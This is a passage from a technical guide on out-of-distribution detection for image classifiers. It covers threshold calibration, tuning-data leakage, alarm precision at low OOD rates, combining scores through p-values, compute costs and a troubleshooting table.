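With 1,000 held-out inputs and a target of 99%, the threshold is the 991st-lowest score. Only nine scores lie above it, so a few odd images can shift it considerably.

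The true false-alarm rate therefore varies with the choice of held-out inputs. If the threshold is the score at rank K and the scores have no ties, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − K and K. Its mean is (N + 1 − K)/(N + 1), or 10/1,001 ≈ 1% in this example. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses the same distribution to plan how much data to collect. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 96%, the accepted share is between 95% and 97% about 90% of the time.

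Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, point out that a false-alarm rate averaged over many held-out sets gives little assurance to someone who has only one. They choose a stricter rank, so that the false-alarm rate stays below the target with a chosen probability. The table applies both rules to a target of accepting 99% of in-distribution inputs. The last column gives the number of inputs above the threshold when the false-alarm rate must be at most 1% with 90% probability.

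| Held-out inputs | Inputs above the usual threshold | Range of the false-alarm rate in 90% of cases | Inputs above the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.05% to 3.0% | Not possible |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.5% to 1.6% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 86 |

The stricter rule needs at least 230 held-out inputs. With 1,000, it lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.6%, so the detector misses more OOD inputs. Collecting more ID data is usually better.

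### Keep the tuning data separate

Some scores have settings, such as α in *MahaVar* or the layer weights of the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance, that an engineer chooses using OOD examples. If the same examples then serve as the test set, the result overstates how well the detector works.

Chance can make the chosen setting look better than it is. If ten settings are equally good, but each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The chosen setting also suits one kind of OOD input. For example, layer weights tuned on house numbers gave a result below chance on photographs of scenes.

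Zhang and colleagues note that earlier papers often chose settings on the test images. They instead set aside separate OOD images for tuning. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes, which they exclude from the test. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. They also hold out ID images for tuning, 1,000 for each CIFAR set and 5,000 for ImageNet-1K. In the first version of OpenOOD, the OOD classes available for training overlapped with those in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

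Using separate classes for tuning and testing removes only part of the advantage. Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O supply both tuning and test images, so tuning can still favour the style of those collections. In ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues tune on 10,000 images from six non-food classes, which resemble the far-OOD test images more than the near-OOD ones. A user who expects a particular kind of unfamiliar input should keep at least one OOD collection from a different source unused until the final test.

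### When OOD inputs are rare

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are. On ICONIC-444, the Gram-matrix score had an average FPR95 of 14.0%, meaning that it accepted 14.0% of OOD inputs when the threshold accepted 95% of ID inputs. Its average FPR99, measured with 99% of ID inputs accepted, was 23.5%. Suppose a sorting machine with these error rates sees 10,000 objects, of which 100 are OOD. At the 95% threshold, it would raise 86 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of alarms would be correct. At the 99% threshold, it would raise about 77 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 44% would be correct.

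At the 95% threshold, the detector flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar objects, which gives 495 false alarms. It also catches 86 of the 100 OOD objects, so 86 of its 581 alarms, or 15%, are correct. At the 99% threshold, it raises 99 false alarms and catches about 77 OOD objects, so 44% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD and the detector catches a share c of them, the share of correct alarms is

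πc / (πc + (1 − π)α)

When OOD inputs are rare, the false-alarm rate α must be below roughly πc for at least half the alarms to be correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were OOD, even the 99% threshold would produce about 100 false alarms and detect fewer than 8 of the 10.

The averages combine four groups of OOD images, some much harder to detect than others. The next table repeats the calculation as if all 100 OOD objects came from one group. The synthetic group simulates camera failures and corrupted data.

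| OOD objects | Caught at 95% | Correct alarms at 95% | Caught at 99% | Correct alarms at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods (near-OOD) | 64 | 11% | 45 | 31% |
| Non-food objects (far-OOD) | 80 | 14% | 63 | 39% |
| Synthetic images | 100 | 17% | 98 | 50% |
| Photographs from other collections | 100 | 17% | 100 | 50% |

At the 99% threshold, the detector misses more than half of the near-OOD objects. The last row shows that even if a detector catches every OOD object, 83% of its alarms are false at the 95% threshold, so a better score would not solve the false-alarm problem.

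The better threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Moving from 95% to 99% saves 396 good objects and lets through about nine more OOD objects on average, or one for every 42 good objects saved. For near-OOD objects alone, it lets through one more for every 21 saved. If a piece of glass in the food is much worse than 42 discarded almonds, the plant should keep the 95% threshold or inspect flagged objects a second time.

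Krumpl and colleagues ask for FPR99 to be reported. The cost of discarded product is one reason to do so, and another is that results at 95% do not reliably predict results at 99%. For example, OpenMax, which estimates a probability for an additional "unknown" class, has a higher AUROC on the near-OOD images than the relative Mahalanobis distance (86.5% against 83.0%) and a slightly lower FPR95 (44.1% against 45.3%). But its FPR99 is 80.2%, compared with 64.3% for the relative distance.

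FPR99 also requires a large test set. The food task in ICONIC-444 has about 97,200 ID test images, so 972 lie above the 99% threshold. The almond task has about 2,700, and its FPR99 depends on only 27 of them.

### Using two scores together

A system can use separate scores for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, such as the relative distance for near-OOD and the background distance for far-OOD. The simplest rule is to set each threshold to accept 97.5% of ID inputs and flag an input if either score exceeds its threshold. If each score falsely flags at most 2.5% of ID inputs, together they falsely flag at most 5%, however strongly the scores are related. The true rates can be higher than this because of the sampling error described above.

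The total is 2.5% if both scores flag the same familiar inputs and 4.9% if they are independent. The actual total is easy to measure on held-out ID data, and if it is well below 5%, both thresholds can be lowered. Confirming the new thresholds then requires another held-out set.

A more flexible approach first converts each score to a p-value, the share of ID inputs that are at least as unusual:

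p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (N + 1)

Converting each score to a p-value puts scores with different units on the same scale. The two-threshold rule, known as the Bonferroni method, flags an input if the smaller p-value is at most 0.025. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a z-score and adds the z-scores.

The table shows how the rules differ for two independent scores and a total false-alarm rate of 5%.

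| p-values | Two thresholds | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0.9 | Flag | Flag | Accept |
| 0.06 and 0.06 | Accept | Flag | Flag |

In the first row, one score gives strong evidence and the other gives none, which is typical of two scores that detect different things. In the second row, both give moderate evidence. Fisher's method handles both cases, but its standard threshold assumes that the scores are independent. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) combines 14 scores through p-values and adds a correction for correlation. An engineer can avoid assuming independence by treating the combined value as a new score and setting its threshold on fresh held-out data.

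Reehorst and Schniter compared such rules on 24 scores from networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average AUROC over four OOD sets was 95.5% for the Bonferroni method, 96.7% for both Fisher's and Stouffer's methods, and 96.8% for their own rule, which gives more weight to evidence of unfamiliarity than to evidence of familiarity. The Bonferroni method should lose less accuracy with two thresholds than with 24, because it divides the permitted false alarms among fewer scores.

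Adding more scores can improve detection on one OOD dataset and worsen it on another. Reehorst and Schniter started with four scores based on class probabilities and added 20 others, including Mahalanobis distances. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of OOD images detected rose from 92.7% to 99.3% for SVHN but fell from 57.6% to 54.3% for CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set.

In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with only two scores. They put a Mahalanobis score and the nearest-neighbour score on a logarithmic scale, then added them. Their Mahalanobis score uses only the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer and ignores the classes. The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18 on OpenOOD's test sets.

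| Training set and OOD group | Mahalanobis part | Nearest neighbour | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |

The combination helps in three of the four cases and hurts in the fourth, where the Mahalanobis part is weakest. The far-OOD averages also obscure drops on individual datasets. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 84.2% to 97.7% on SVHN but fell from 82.4% to 77.7% on MNIST.

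*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) plots three uncorrelated scores in pairs for ImageNet-200 and Textures, and shows that two scores together separate ID and OOD images better than either does alone. It also requires that a flagged input stay flagged if either score becomes more unusual. The two-threshold rule meets this condition, but a classifier trained on the two scores without this constraint might not.

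### Compute and memory

The scores differ greatly in what they store. The table gives estimates for a ResNet-34 with 512 penultimate features and 32-bit numbers. The last column shows how many multiplications are needed to score one CIFAR-10 image, in addition to the roughly 1.2 billion the network uses.

| Score | Stored values | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and one matrix | 1.1 MB | 3.1 MB | 0.3 million |
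| Relative Mahalanobis distance | One more mean and matrix | 2.1 MB | 4.1 MB | 0.5 million |
| Nearest neighbour | Every training vector | 102 MB | 2.5 GB | 26 million |
| Gram-matrix score | Two limits per row sum, order and class | 18 MB | 1.8 GB | 4 billion |

The Gram-matrix figures are based on orders 1 to 10, all the layer outputs in the Vector Institute's code, and a program that forms every full matrix before summing its rows. Storing only the row sums saves memory but doesn't reduce the computation needed to form the matrices. Using fewer layers or orders, as in Gram-OOD\*, reduces both.

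The memory needed for the Mahalanobis distances grows with the number of classes but not with the number of training images, while the nearest-neighbour score needs more memory for every image added. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) describes a related method that stores image features and density values, which take up 8 GB.

Fitting is also quick. In *MM++* (2026), fitting the scaled Mahalanobis distance for a ViT-B/16 took 16 seconds, or 55 seconds for a version with two layers. Yahiaoui and colleagues took 60 seconds to build their boxes for CIFAR-100, including 46 seconds to run the network.

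Measured speeds depend heavily on the software. In *GradPCA* (2025), the Mahalanobis distance processed about four times as many ImageNet images per second as the nearest-neighbour score. *TriScore* (2026) reports 380 seconds for a nearest-neighbour test on CIFAR-10, compared with 41 seconds for ASH, which needs no stored features. But in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), the nearest-neighbour score took only 4% to 26% longer than the energy score. That implementation stores features as 16-bit numbers. The extra time matters less with larger networks because they are already slow, and storing only a sample of the training vectors reduces it further.

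For most systems, the relative distance adds almost no computation to the plain Mahalanobis distance, so there is little reason not to compute both. The Gram-matrix score needs a speed test on the target hardware before anything else.

### Symptoms and checks

The table lists common problems, with the likeliest cause of each and a way to confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
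| Good far-OOD results, but near-OOD results close to chance | Early layers or shared directions dominate the score | Use the penultimate layer alone and compare the plain and relative distances |
| Obviously strange inputs get a normal relative distance | They differ only in directions that all classes share | Look at their background distance |
| Scores follow feature length | Lengths vary more than the Gaussian model predicts | Plot score against length, then refit with vectors scaled to length one |
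| Blank images look normal | Short feature vectors lie close to a class mean | Score black and single-coloured images with and without scaling |
| Many Gram-matrix scores are exactly zero | The ranges are too wide, or high orders overflow | Count overflowed entries, then replace minimum and maximum with quantiles |
| One layer dominates the Gram-matrix score | A limit is close to zero, so the deviation becomes huge | List the largest deviations with their limits |
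| New ID inputs score much higher than training inputs | There are too few images for the covariance matrix, or the network has overfitted | Refit with more images or with shrinkage |
| High AUROC, but also high FPR95 or FPR99 | A small group of ID inputs scores as very unusual | Inspect the highest-scoring ID inputs for wrong labels and rare subtypes |
| AUROC far below 50% | The sign is reversed, or OOD inputs land near a class mean | Check the sign on random noise, then see which classes the network predicts |
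| Good results on one OOD set only | The settings suit that set | Test on an untouched set from another source |
| False alarms rise after installation | The device, image quality or mix of classes has changed | Compare scores by device and date, and measure the classifier's accuracy on recent inputs |
| Published results do not reproduce | The code or the definition of FPR95 differs | Compare layers, ranges, scaling and the positive class |
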